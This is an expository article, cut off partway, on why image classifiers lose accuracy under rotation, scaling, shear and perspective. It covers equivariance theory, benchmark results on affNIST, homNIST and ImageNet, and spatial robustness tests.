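# Image classifiers under affine and projective transformations: why accuracy falls and how far equivariance restores it

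## What are affine and projective transformations, and what would it mean for a classifier to be invariant to them?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "7" for a scan of a handwritten digit or "fish" for a photograph of a fish. Many classifiers learn from pictures that are mostly upright and centred, because that is how people tend to photograph and scan things. In use, the same content may arrive rotated, enlarged, slanted or photographed from an angle, and the classifier often gives it a different label even though the correct one has not changed. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, give microscopy, aerial imagery and document analysis as settings where an upright pose cannot be assumed.

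Two families of maps of the plane describe most of these changes. An affine transformation is any combination of rotation, scaling, shear (a slant, as in italic type), reflection and shift. It keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. A projective transformation, also called a homography, keeps straight lines straight but may make parallel lines converge, as the edges of a road do in a photograph. Every affine transformation is also a projective one.

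### How a matrix moves an image

Affine and projective transformations move the colours in an image without changing the colours themselves. *Warping and resampling*, a chapter of an MIT textbook, compares this to printing a photograph on a sheet of rubber and stretching the sheet.

To write such a map as a matrix, one gives every point (x, y) a third coordinate, fixed at 1. The extra coordinate is there for the shifts: a 2x2 matrix always leaves the origin where it is, so it could never move a whole picture sideways. Points written this way are in homogeneous coordinates, and an affine transformation multiplies them by a 3x3 matrix with six free entries:

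```
| x' |   | a  b  s |   | x |        x' = a·x + b·y + s
| y' | = | c  d  t | · | y |        y' = c·x + d·y + t
| 1  |   | 0  0  1 |   | 1 |
```

The numbers s and t shift the image, and a, b, c and d determine the rest of the transformation. A rotation by the angle θ has a = d = cos θ, b = −sin θ and c = sin θ. Setting a = d = 2 and b = c = 0 doubles the image's width and height, and setting a = d = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0 slants it.

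A projective transformation frees two more entries, in the bottom row:

```
| X |   | a  b  s |   | x |         w  = p·x + q·y + 1
| Y | = | c  d  t | · | y |         x' = (a·x + b·y + s) / w
| w |   | p  q  1 |   | 1 |         y' = (c·x + d·y + t) / w
```

The third coordinate of the result, w, now varies from point to point. Dividing by w brings the point back to the image plane and produces perspective. *Projective Mappings for Image Warping* (Heckbert, 1999) explains that multiplying all nine entries by the same nonzero number doesn't change the map, because the division cancels that number. The matrix therefore has only eight free parameters, and we can set the corner entry to 1 unless the map sends the origin to infinity.

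A small example shows what the bottom row does. Take the identity matrix, which moves nothing, and replace its bottom row with (0.05, 0, 1). Points on the horizontal axis then move as follows:

| x | w = 0.05x + 1 | new position x / w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.67 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 |

The point 10 lay halfway between 0 and 20, but its new position, 6.67, is not halfway between their new positions, 0 and 10. An affine map has no division, so it always sends the midpoint of two points to the midpoint of their images. The division also makes parallel lines converge. The horizontal lines at heights 0 and 10 are 10 apart at x = 0, but the points that came from x = 20 are 5 apart, and those from x = 180 are only 1 apart. Both lines approach a common vanishing point at (20, 0).

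*Homographies*, a chapter of another MIT textbook, derives two cases in which projective transformations arise: when a camera turns on the spot, and when it views a flat surface from different positions. A digit on a sheet of paper is an example of the second case. When a camera moves around a solid object such as a chair, near parts shift more than far ones and new surfaces come into view, and no 3x3 matrix can reproduce these changes. Projective transformations therefore cover only part of what people loosely call a change of viewpoint in photographs.

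Standard software transforms an image by working backwards from the output, as *Geometric Image Transformations*, the manual for the widely used open-source vision library OpenCV, describes. For every output pixel, the program applies the inverse map and looks up the colour at the matching place in the source. This avoids a problem with moving each source pixel to its new place. Because a digital image is a grid of samples, stretched regions would end up with holes, and in squeezed regions several pixels would land on the same spot. In the example above, the inverse is x = x′ / (1 − 0.05x′), so output pixel 5 takes its colour from position 6.67, between source pixels 6 and 7. Bilinear interpolation, a common default, blends the neighbours by closeness, here one third of pixel 6 plus two thirds of pixel 7. If the lookup falls outside the source, the program fills in black or repeats the border.

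On real pixels, a transformation can be undone only approximately. Rotating a picture by ten degrees and then back leaves it slightly softer than the original, and it may lose its corners. The theory treats an image as continuous and unbounded, so that every transformation has an exact inverse.

### Groups, and transformations in small steps

What the remedies exploit is that these transformations can be combined and undone. Mathematicians call a set of transformations a group if it meets these conditions:

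- doing one member after another gives a member of the set;
- in a chain of three, it makes no difference which neighbouring pair one combines first;
- the set contains the identity;
- every member has an inverse in the set.

Invertible affine maps form a group, and so do invertible projective maps once the plane is extended to include points at infinity. The extension is needed because some points have no finite destination, such as those with x = −20 in the example, where w is zero. Heckbert adds the points at infinity, and every projective map with an invertible matrix is then one-to-one and has a projective inverse.

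Composing two maps means multiplying their matrices, and the order usually matters. For example, doubling and then shifting by 3 sends the point 1 to 5, while shifting first and then doubling sends it to 8.

The four rotations by multiples of 90° form a finite group. Rotations by any angle form a Lie group, which is a group whose members make up a smooth space and whose composition and inversion are smooth. The affine and projective groups are also Lie groups, with dimensions six and eight, matching their parameter counts.

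The Lie algebra of a Lie group is the flat space that touches the group at the identity and approximates it nearby. Its members are infinitesimal transformations, which are the directions in which a picture can begin to turn, stretch or tilt. *Enabling Equivariance for Arbitrary Lie Groups* (MacDonald, Ramasinghe and Lucey, 2021) gives both algebras. The affine algebra is all 3x3 matrices with a bottom row of zeros, and the projective algebra is all 3x3 matrices whose diagonal sums to zero. Adding or scaling matrices in an algebra always gives another matrix in it, which is not true of the transformations themselves. Each algebra also has a product, the Lie bracket [A, B] = AB − BA, which is zero when A and B commute.

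The exponential map leads from the algebra back to the group. For matrices it is the same series as for numbers:

```
exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + ...
```

Let J be the infinitesimal rotation, with −1 and 1 in the places of b and c and zeros elsewhere. Then exp(θJ) is the rotation by θ. The higher terms of the series are needed here. For a quarter turn, θ is about 1.571, and the first two terms alone would send the point (10, 0) to (10, 15.7), while the full series correctly sends it to (0, 10). Perspective is simpler because the series stops after two terms. Let N be the matrix with a 1 in the bottom left corner and zeros elsewhere. Then N² = 0, and exp(0.05N) is the matrix of the worked example. Applying that map twice gives exp(0.1N), which sends the point 20 to 6.67.

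The exponential map does not always reach the whole group. In *Lie Algebra Canonicalization*, Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2024) recall the standard result that the map reaches all of the part of the group connected to the identity if that part is compact, as the rotations are, but is not guaranteed to do so otherwise. The affine and projective groups are not compact, because they can enlarge an image without limit. For example, a half-turn followed by a doubling of the height, which sends (x, y) to (−x, −2y), is an affine map that no single exponential produces, although two in succession do. This problem held up the field for a while. According to MacDonald and colleagues, earlier ways of building convolutions on Lie groups assumed that the exponential map reaches the whole group, and so excluded the affine and projective groups, the two that matter most for images.

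### Invariance and equivariance

Write g·x for the image that results when the transformation g acts on the image x. The orbit of x under a group G is the set of all versions of x that the group can produce:

```
G·x = { g·x : g in G }
```

The orbit of a handwritten 7 under rotation is a closed loop of images, one for each angle. The orbit of a perfect ring rotated about its centre contains only one image. The orbit of a typical digit under the affine group is a six-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of all 28 by 28 pixel images.

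A classifier f is invariant to G if its output is the same for every version of an image:

```
f(g·x) = f(x)      for every g in G and every image x
```

In Lindner and colleagues' terms, an invariant classifier gives every image in an orbit the same label. That label need not be correct, since a program that labels every picture "7" is also invariant. Full invariance can also be undesirable, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9 and the two need different labels. Real networks at best satisfy the equation approximately, a property that Schmidt and Stober (2024), in *Tilt your Head*, call pseudo-invariance.

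Equivariance is the weaker and more useful property for the inside of a network. A layer φ is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a known, matching way:

```
φ(g·x) = g·φ(x)    for every g in G and every x
```

The g on the right acts on the layer's output, and it may act differently there than on the image. For instance, rotating the input could shift the output. The familiar case is an ordinary convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across the image. If the image moves three pixels to the right, the filter's responses do too, except near the borders.

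Equivariant layers followed by an invariant last layer make an invariant classifier. With φ for the equivariant part and c for the last layer, the proof takes two lines:

```
c(φ(g·x)) = c(g·φ(x))      because φ is equivariant
          = c(φ(x))        because c is invariant
```

If φ consists of many equivariant layers, each layer passes g on to the next until c removes it. A network that was invariant from the first layer on would lose the relative positions of parts, which often identify an object. For example, a layer that registered a loop and a stroke but discarded their positions could hardly separate a 6 from a 9, even when both are upright. Equivariant layers keep this information until the network has used it.

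### Train on clean images, test on transformed ones

Schmidt and Stober state the test for invariance formally. The procedure is to train the classifier on untransformed images, then apply a randomly drawn transformation g to each image x in the usual test set and keep its label y. The classifier passes on an example if it assigns y to g·x. "Untransformed" here means as collected. Handwriting naturally slants, so the training images already contain some shear, though much less than the test images.

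The standard version of the test is to train a classifier on the handwritten digits in MNIST and evaluate it on affNIST, which contains similar digits under random affine transformations. MacDonald and colleagues added a projective counterpart, homNIST.

Such an experiment measures clean accuracy, on the original test images, and transformed accuracy, on transformed versions of the same images. For an exactly invariant classifier the two would be equal, apart from the effects of information lost in resampling and cropping, so the gap between them is a natural measure of the problem. A gap of zero does not prove invariance, though, because a classifier could get different images wrong in the two conditions and still have the same accuracy.

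The transformations in these tests come from a bounded range rather than a whole group. Lindner and colleagues draw rotations from the full circle but limit shear factors to between −0.5 and 0.5 and scale factors to between 1/1.8 and 1.8. These scalings do not form a group, since enlarging twice by 1.8 gives a factor of 3.24, which is outside the range. Schmidt and Stober combine rotation, uniform scaling and shear. They call this the special linear group, but that group strictly includes only maps that preserve area, which scaling does not. A good score therefore supports a claim only about the tested range.

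Training only on untransformed images is essential to the protocol. If a network has trained on rotated digits, rotated test digits resemble its training data, and the test measures ordinary generalisation. Without such training, success has to come from the network's structure or from some procedure at test time. It is less clear whether this restriction reflects real conditions, since large models train on enormous and varied collections with transformed copies added. Kim, Kaba and colleagues (2026) write in *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* that even such models commonly generalise poorly to transformed images, but they cite a 2019 benchmark best known for noise, blur and weather effects, which is weak support for a claim about current models.

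Geometric transformations such as rotation or a change of perspective move pixel values and have an inverse, so that g⁻¹·(g·x) = x, up to the losses from resampling. Noise overwrites pixel values and blur mixes each value with its neighbours, so both lose information that no later step can fully restore. Geometric transformations also have far fewer unknowns. Six numbers specify an affine map and eight specify a homography, whereas independent noise on a 28 by 28 image involves 784. Three pairs of matching points are enough to determine an affine map, and four are enough for a homography.

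Geometric transformations can change pixel values far more than mild noise does. If a pattern of alternating black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted by one pixel across the stripes, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. A network that tolerates small changes in pixel values won't necessarily tolerate such a shift.

Three kinds of remedy use the group structure of these transformations. Equivariant networks build it into their layers, for example through group convolution, which slides a filter over all the transformations in a group and adds up the responses using the Haar measure, a notion of volume suited to the group. Learned straightening modules estimate the transformation from the image and correct it before classification. Test-time methods leave a trained classifier unchanged and search for the transformation that returns each image to a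 standard version, a step called canonicalization. The alternative to all three is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training images to the training set.

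## How much accuracy do image classifiers lose on transformed images?

Networks without any of the remedies lose between 11 and 44 percentage points on the standard digit tests. On photographs, accuracy falls by one or two points when the picture is rotated by ten degrees and by 25 to 30 when it is turned on its side. These are average losses, and choosing the most damaging small rotation and shift for each photograph can reduce accuracy much more.

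### Handwritten digits

The affNIST test set contains 320,000 images, 32 for each of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. Each image is 40x40 pixels, which leaves room to shift and enlarge the digit.

The homNIST set also has 32 versions of each test digit. MacDonald and colleagues sampled the homographies uniformly under Haar measure. They had to sample from a bounded part of the group because the whole group has infinite volume. They kept the affine component milder than in affNIST to rule out edge effects such as strokes running off the canvas.

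MacDonald and colleagues quote 66% accuracy on affNIST for a conventional convolutional network from 2017 with 35.4 million parameters. Shumaylov and colleagues report a convolutional network that scored 98.5% on clean digits and 62.9% on affNIST. In 2026 Kim and colleagues tested ResNet18, an 18-layer network, after training it on MNIST digits padded to 40x40. It scored 99.35% on clean digits, 55.48% on affNIST and 87.95% on homNIST. They used random subsets of 10,000 images from the two transformed sets, so the standard error of each of those two scores is well under one percentage point. The 2026 affNIST score is the lowest of the three, but the architectures and training runs differ too much to establish a trend.

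"Collapse" is a fair word for ResNet18's fall to 55.48% on affNIST, but too strong for its fall to 87.95% on homNIST, where it still got about seven in eight digits right. Both scores are far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The change looks worse when measured by errors. ResNet18 got 0.65% of the clean digits wrong, and its error rate was about 19 times as high on homNIST and 68 times as high on affNIST.

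Scores are higher on homNIST even though homographies add perspective. MacDonald and colleagues saw the same pattern in one of their comparison networks and attributed it to homNIST's milder affine part. The higher scores therefore don't show that networks cope well with perspective, because neither test set isolates it.

### Photographs

Rotating or shrinking a photograph leaves visible gaps because the photograph originally filled its frame. A digit on a black background is easier to rotate because the black pixels that fill the empty corners blend into the background.

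*Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (Maheshwari, 2022) tested off-the-shelf networks on transformed versions of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are convolutional networks with 50 and 152 layers. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and learns how the patches relate. The table gives the percentage of images for which each network's first choice was correct.

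| Transformation | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.1 | 78.3 | 76.6 |
| rotation by 10° | 74.5 | 77.1 | 74.4 |
| rotation by 45° | 60.9 | 65.9 | 59.9 |
| rotation by 90° | 49.7 | 53.4 | 46.5 |
| enlargement by 20% | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.8 |
| shrinking to half size | 59.5 | 64.5 | 58.8 |
| shrinking to one fifth | 4.7 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| shift by half the width | 46.8 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
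| upside-down flip | 51.6 | 54.1 | 46.9 |

The 10° rotation and the 20% enlargement reduced accuracy by between 0.8 and 2.2 points. Maheshwari complains that researchers publish new models for improvements smaller than this. The complaint is reasonable for leaderboards, but a loss of one or two points is mild for most uses.

The large losses are harder to interpret because some of these transformations destroy information. Shifting a picture by half its width pushes half of it out of the frame, and shrinking it to one fifth of its width and height leaves it only 4% of its former area. No classifier could fully recover from either. Flipping a picture upside down discards nothing, yet accuracy falls by 24 to 30 points. The networks still classify about half of the flipped pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories.

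Rotating a solid object brings new surfaces into view, unlike rotating a picture of it. In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny (2023) rendered 17 three-dimensional models, each from an ImageNet category, at angles between 11° and 349° from upright, and tested 38 networks on the resulting 27,540 images. Accuracy was 29.5% lower on average than for the same objects within 10° of upright. The best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, lost 14.5%, and the worst lost 45.5%.

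A person would be unlikely to make some of the best network's remaining errors, such as mistaking a tank rotated by 90° for a shield. Others may be unavoidable. Abbas and Deny point out that a jeep seen from below could be any sort of car. They kept only objects that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, so upright accuracy started high and left room for a large drop.

They also rotated the objects within the image plane, which is an affine transformation of the object but not of the background. For most networks, this reduced accuracy only slightly less than turning the object out of the plane. This suggests that most of the loss comes from the unfamiliar orientation rather than the missing surfaces.

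Accuracy fell less on real footage than on rendered objects. Abbas and Deny sampled about 10,000 frames from videos that people had filmed while walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy was 5.2% lower on these frames than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, though four networks with very large training sets did nearly as well on the frames as on the photographs. People who walk around a chair rarely film it from underneath, so the footage is probably a better guide to everyday variation in viewpoint than the rendered objects are.

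### Vision-language models and self-supervised transformers

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 evaluate vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The newest models tested are GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-VL. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the older Qwen2.5-VL. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the scores may understate what current systems can do.

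Qiu and colleagues showed these models a picture together with a copy rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°, and asked which of seven objects the pictures showed. Every model identified every photograph correctly, and scores on sketches were between 94.5% and 97.5%. This is weak evidence of invariance, because a model could have ignored the rotated copy and still scored 100% by using the upright picture.

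The models did worse when asked whether the second image was a rotation of the first. Half of the pairs were rotations and half showed different things, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Images | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| photographs | 99.5 | 92.7 | 64.6 |
| sketches of objects | 92.3 | 86.5 | 52.8 |
| printed English letters | 74.3 | 89.3 | 65.8 |
| handwritten English letters | 67.8 | 68.3 | 56.0 |
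| characters from 50 scripts | 75.6 | 76.9 | 56.6 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising the object and capture little of its geometry. The pattern fits this conclusion, but the rows are not strictly comparable because the photographs and sketches were rotated by multiples of 90° and the letters by 10° to 90°.

Models nearly always rejected pairs of different characters, but they also rejected many true rotations. GPT-5.2 accepted only 53% of the rotated printed letters. A bias towards answering "no" explains part of this. When Qiu and colleagues put two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 accepted 85% of rotated Malayalam characters, up from 34%, and wrongly accepted only slightly more of the mismatched pairs. The examples did not help Gemini-2.5-Pro, whose acceptance rate fell from 38% to 34%.

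Their experiment on size comes closer to testing invariance, because the models had to judge whether two images showed the same character regardless of scale. The second image showed the character at 10% to 90% of its original size. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on printed English letters but only 74% to 83% on the 50 scripts. In a control with identical, unscaled images from the 50 scripts, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro recognized every pair as the same character. They recognized only 66% and 75% of the pairs in which one character had shrunk, so the change in size caused these errors. The small Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognized 62.8% of the identical pairs and 61.8% of the shrunken ones, so its failures had almost nothing to do with scale.

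Other tests require the model to reason about the rotation itself. In *RotBench* (2025), models had to identify whether a picture was upright or rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°. Gemini-2.5-Flash was right on all the upright pictures, 72% of those rotated by 180° and 30% of those rotated by 90°. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports that many models can read an image both before and after a 180° rotation, but cannot predict from the original what the rotated image will show.

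A model that scores low on naming or predicting rotations may still classify rotated objects correctly. Those tasks require information about pose, which an exactly invariant classifier would discard.

The same distinction arises with self-supervised transformers, which learn from images without category labels. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to tell a rotated object from a rotated mirror image, using the internal features of DINOv2 and DINOv3, two self-supervised models from Meta, and of CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions. All three model families did better than a transformer trained on category labels, and the middle layers usually held more of the needed information than the last ones. On the hardest task, block figures under unrestricted 3D rotation, only the largest DINOv3 succeeded,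 and only around its 18th layer. Mason and colleagues suggest that training on category labels favours invariance and so discards pose. If they are right, a transformer that fails their test could still be good at naming rotated objects.

Qiu and colleagues compared the features of upright and rotated characters and found that similarity fell at larger angles for every image encoder they tried, most steeply for DINOv2. This is some direct evidence that the features are not invariant, but it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost. None of these experiments measures how often a recent vision-language model names the object in a rotated photograph when it isn't also given an upright copy.

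### Average loss and worst-case loss

The digit and photograph scores above average over transformations. A stricter measure counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets every allowed version of it right:

```
average accuracy     =  share of pairs (x, g) with f(g·x) = y
worst-case accuracy  =  share of images x with f(g·x) = y for every allowed g
```

A classifier's average accuracy over transformations can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every allowed transformation. If a classifier fails on 5% of the allowed transformations of every image, its average accuracy is 95% and its worst-case accuracy is zero.

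Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, approached the worst case by measuring how far one has to transform an image before the label changes. Their score for an image I is

```
score(I) = min d(e, g) / ‖I‖     over all g with f(g·I) ≠ f(I)
```

where e is the identity and ‖I‖ is the square root of the summed squared pixel values. A high score means that only a large transformation changes the label.

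The distance d is hard to define because degrees of rotation and pixels of shift have no common unit. Comparing the original and transformed images pixel by pixel doesn't work either, because once a small shape no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further or turning it adds nothing to the pixel difference. Fawzi and Frossard therefore transform the image gradually and add up the small pixel changes along the way. The distance d is the total for the shortest path from the original image to the transformed one. A score of 1.5 means that the changes along that path add up to 1.5 times the norm of the image.

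Their algorithm finds the path by laying a grid over the possible transformations and working outwards from the identity, always visiting the nearest unvisited point next. It stops at the first transformation that changes the label. On MNIST, with shifts, rotations and changes of size all allowed, a linear classifier scored 0.6 on average and a small convolutional network 1.5. Clean accuracy did not always predict the score. When only shifts were allowed, the convolutional network scored 1.7 and a system built on scattering, a fixed set of filters designed for stability under deformation, scored 2.1, although the convolutional network had the slightly lower clean error rate (0.7% against 0.8%).

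On CIFAR-10, a set of 32x32 colour photographs in ten categories, the scores were much lower. When an image's score was average or lower, Fawzi and Frossard could hardly see a difference between the original and the transformed version that the classifier labelled differently.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) counted the images that a network misclassified under at least one transformation in a fixed range. The range covered rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size in each direction. Their attack tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, for a total of 775 versions of each image.

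| Test set | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the grid attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 31% |

The ImageNet network was a ResNet-50. In Maheshwari's test, which applied the same transformation to every image, that architecture scored 69.4% after a 25° rotation and 75.4% after a shift of a tenth of the image width. The ImageNet network's accuracy fell to 31% when an attacker chose a combination of rotation and shift separately for each image. The attacker needs only the network's predictions to do this.

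An attack that follows the gradient of the network's loss, changing the angle and shift step by step in whichever direction makes the network do worse, would take less computation than grid search. This method works well for finding harmful changes to individual pixels, but Engstrom and colleagues found it much weaker for rotations and shifts, because the loss rises and falls many times as the image turns and moves, and the search gets stuck on minor peaks. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) later confirmed that grid search finds the most damaging cases. A finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly further, so a coarse grid seems to come close to the true worst case.

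Grid search is practical for rotations and shifts because together they have only three parameters. With ten values for each parameter, an affine grid would need a million versions of every image, and a projective grid would need a hundred million. This makes the worst case for affine or projective transformations harder to establish, but it is at least as bad as the figures in the table if the range includes the same rotations and shifts.

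Engstrom and colleagues also tested defences. Adding randomly rotated and shifted copies to the training set largely solved the problem on MNIST but helped only a little on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They got further by training on the worst of ten random versions of each image, and by taking a majority vote over several slightly transformed copies at test time. On ImageNet their best model reached 56% under the grid attack, up from 34% for training with random copies alone but still well below the standard network's 76% on clean images. Training for robustness to small changes in individual pixels did not make networks robust to rotation and shift.

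### What governs the size of the loss

Larger transformations generally do more damage, but the loss is not proportional to their size. In Maheshwari's data, ResNet-50's loss grows faster than the angle, from 0.6 points at 5° to 1.6 at 10°, 6.7 at 25° and 15.3 at 45°. Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018), in *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that two older ImageNet networks gave stable answers up to a threshold that depended on the kind of transformation and on the object. The networks were equally confident about an orange at every angle. For objects with a suitable symmetry, confidence dropped as the picture turned and recovered at 180°. Abbas and Deny likewise found that accuracy was lowest at 90°, not 180°. The loss depends on how unusual the object looks, and the angle is only a rough measure of that.

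Combining transformations lowers accuracy further. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects about three axes at once, accuracy was between 6% and 16.5% lower than with one axis. When they also changed the objects' size, the total drop compared with upright objects ranged from 24.5% to 78.2%. For most networks, multiplying the accuracy under rotation alone by the accuracy under scaling alone predicted the combined accuracy well. A network that is right 80% of the time under one and 70% under the other should be right about 56% of the time under both. Nobody has shown that this rule holds for affNIST, but it would help explain why digit classifiers lose much more accuracy under a mixture of rotation, scaling, shear and shift than photograph classifiers lose under a single mild transformation.

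Models differ less than one might expect. At 45°, ResNet-152 loses 12.4 points, ResNet-50 15.3 and ViT-B/16 16.7, so the transformer has no advantage over the convolutional networks. Architecture and training objective also made little difference across the 38 networks that Abbas and Deny tested. Depth can help. In Fawzi and Frossard's experiments, adding a third layer raised the invariance score strongly, though it lowered the error on CIFAR-10 only from 25.0% to 22.7%. Size also helps if there is enough training data. EfficientNet-L2, with 480 million parameters, was the best network on unusual poses, while a version with 66 million parameters, trained by the same method on the same 300 million images, did about as well as many networks with far smaller training sets.

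Training data seems to matter most. In Abbas and Deny's tests, networks trained on ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories tended to do worst, those trained on its larger version with about 21,000 categories did better, and the best were trained on hundreds of millions of images or more. But SWAG, a family of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did not beat Noisy Student, which was trained on 300 million. Abbas and Deny point to the training procedure, which included artificially rotated and sheared copies for Noisy Student but only cropped and mirrored ones for SWAG. Noisy Student was especially robust when the whole image was rotated, but less so when the object was rotated against an upright background.

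This kind of learning is specific to particular transformations. The networks in Maheshwari's table lose at most 0.22 points of accuracy when images are flipped left to right, but at least 24 when they are flipped upside down, even though the two flips differ only by a half-turn. A mirrored street still looks like a street, and standard training recipes include mirrored copies of the photographs but not upside-down ones.

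## Why does a convolutional network tolerate shifts but not rotation, scaling, shear or perspective?

A convolution is equivariant to shifts whatever its filter weights, but not generally to rotation, scaling, shear or perspective. A network has to learn to tolerate these from its training images, most of which are upright.

### Where the proof for shifts breaks down

A convolutional layer places a small filter F at every position u of an image I, multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels under them and adds up the products:

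```
(I ⋆ F)(u) = Σ I(y) · F(y − u)          summing over all pixels y
```

Shifting the image by s replaces I(y) with I(y − s). Writing z for y − s gives

```
Σ I(y − s) · F(y − u) = Σ I(z) · F(z − (u − s)) = (I ⋆ F)(u − s)
```

This is the original output shifted by s. The proof works because the filter depends only on the difference between two positions, which a shift doesn't change.

A rotation R replaces I(y) with I(R⁻¹y). Writing z for R⁻¹y gives

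```
Σ I(R⁻¹y) · F(y − u) = Σ I(z) · F(Rz − u) = Σ I(z) · F(R(z − R⁻¹u))
```

For equivariance, the last expression would have to contain F(z − R⁻¹u), but there is an extra R inside the filter. Convolving the rotated image therefore gives the same result as convolving the original image with F rotated in the opposite direction, then rotating the output.

The smallest edge detector shows the effect. It covers two neighbouring pixels in a row and subtracts the left one from the right one.

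```
image      responses      turned by 90°   responses
0 0 1 1    0 1 0          0 0 0 0         0 0 0
0 0 1 1    0 1 0          0 0 0 0         0 0 0
0 0 1 1    0 1 0          1 1 1 1         0 0 0
0 0 1 1    0 1 0          1 1 1 1         0 0 0
```

The responses to the vertical edge add up to 4. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the column of ones moves too and the total is still 4. After a quarter turn, every response is zero because neighbours within a row are now equal. A rotation-equivariant layer would produce a horizontal row of ones.

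*Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Motyka, 2022), a master's thesis at TU Delft, identifies two ways a layer can still be equivariant to rotation. Its filters can look the same when rotated, as a round blob does, or the layer can contain rotated copies of each filter. With these copies, rotating the image moves a response from one channel (the output of one filter) to another. Group convolution includes such copies by design.

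Scaling and shear break the proof in the same way, with another matrix in place of R, and would require enlarged or slanted filters. Perspective is worse because the required filter changes with position. No single replacement filter works for the perspective map worked through earlier, because details near the origin keep their size while those near (20, 0) shrink to a quarter of their width and half their height.

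### Why even shifts cause errors

Global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over the whole image, turns equivariance to shifts into invariance because the average doesn't depend on where the responses are. Azulay and Weiss (2018) prove in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that this pooling makes a network fully invariant to shifts as long as the network never discards any responses.

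Practical networks do discard responses, often every second one in each direction, to shrink their feature maps and save computation. Suppose the layer in the example keeps the first and third columns of responses. The original image gives 0 1 0 in each row, so the ones disappear and the total is 0. After a one-pixel shift, each row is 0 0 1 and the total is 4.

This is aliasing. The samples are too far apart to capture fine detail, so their values depend on how the detail lines up with the grid. Azulay and Weiss show that pooling stays invariant if the sampling rate is at least twice the highest frequency in the feature map. Blurring the responses before discarding any brings them closer to meeting this condition. With blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the remaining columns add up to ½ per row both before and after the shift. Zhang introduced a blurring step of this kind, BlurPool, in 2019.

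Blurring before downsampling doesn't remove all aliasing. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) explains that the nonlinear functions between layers create new high frequencies, which can be too high for the grid to represent. When the image moves, an aliased pattern moves by the wrong distance and sometimes backwards, as the spokes of a turning wheel can appear to do on film.

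Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel shift changed a network's top prediction on ImageNet photographs. Shifting the crop window changed the predictions of VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121 5% to 14% of the time. Shrinking the photograph and shifting it inside a black frame changed them 11% to 29% of the time. The networks had not trained on framed pictures, so the lower range is the better guide to ordinary use. Classifiers that used only the early layers of these networks changed their predictions less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth, as expected if repeated downsampling is the cause.

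Some older networks, such as VGG-16, also end in fully connected layers, which give every position its own weights and so undo the equivariance of the layers before them. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, replaced these layers with global average pooling and one small output layer. On 160 ImageNet categories and shifts of up to 50 pixels, the average loss relative to centred images fell from 0.09 to 0.06, and a variant that pooled at several depths reached 0.05. In a small test on MNIST, accuracy still rose and fell periodically with the shift, peaking at multiples of the pooling size, a pattern characteristic of aliasing. As the researchers expected, the change gave no protection against rotation.

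The remaining failures under shifts come from image borders. The proof for shifts assumes an infinite plane, but a real image has edges, and networks usually pad them with zeros. On a plain white image with a zero added to the left of each row, the edge filter responds only at the left border. Later layers can use such responses to locate features within the frame. Motyka cites earlier work showing that convolutional networks learn filters that exploit this.

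Theoretical work often avoids borders by letting the image wrap around, so that pixels leaving on the right return on the left. Cameras don't do this. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated realistic shifts by moving a crop inside a larger photograph, so that one column of pixels leaves and a new one enters. They counted an image as stable only if no shift of the given size changed the result. Besides ResNet-50 and DINOv2, they tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and AFC, a convolutional network with guaranteed invariance to wrap-around shifts.

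| Model | same label, 1 pixel | same label, 9 pixels | same nearest image, 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 69.8% | 46.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 85.4% | 65.3% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 93.5% | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| AFC | 97.3% | 87.7% | 89.8% |

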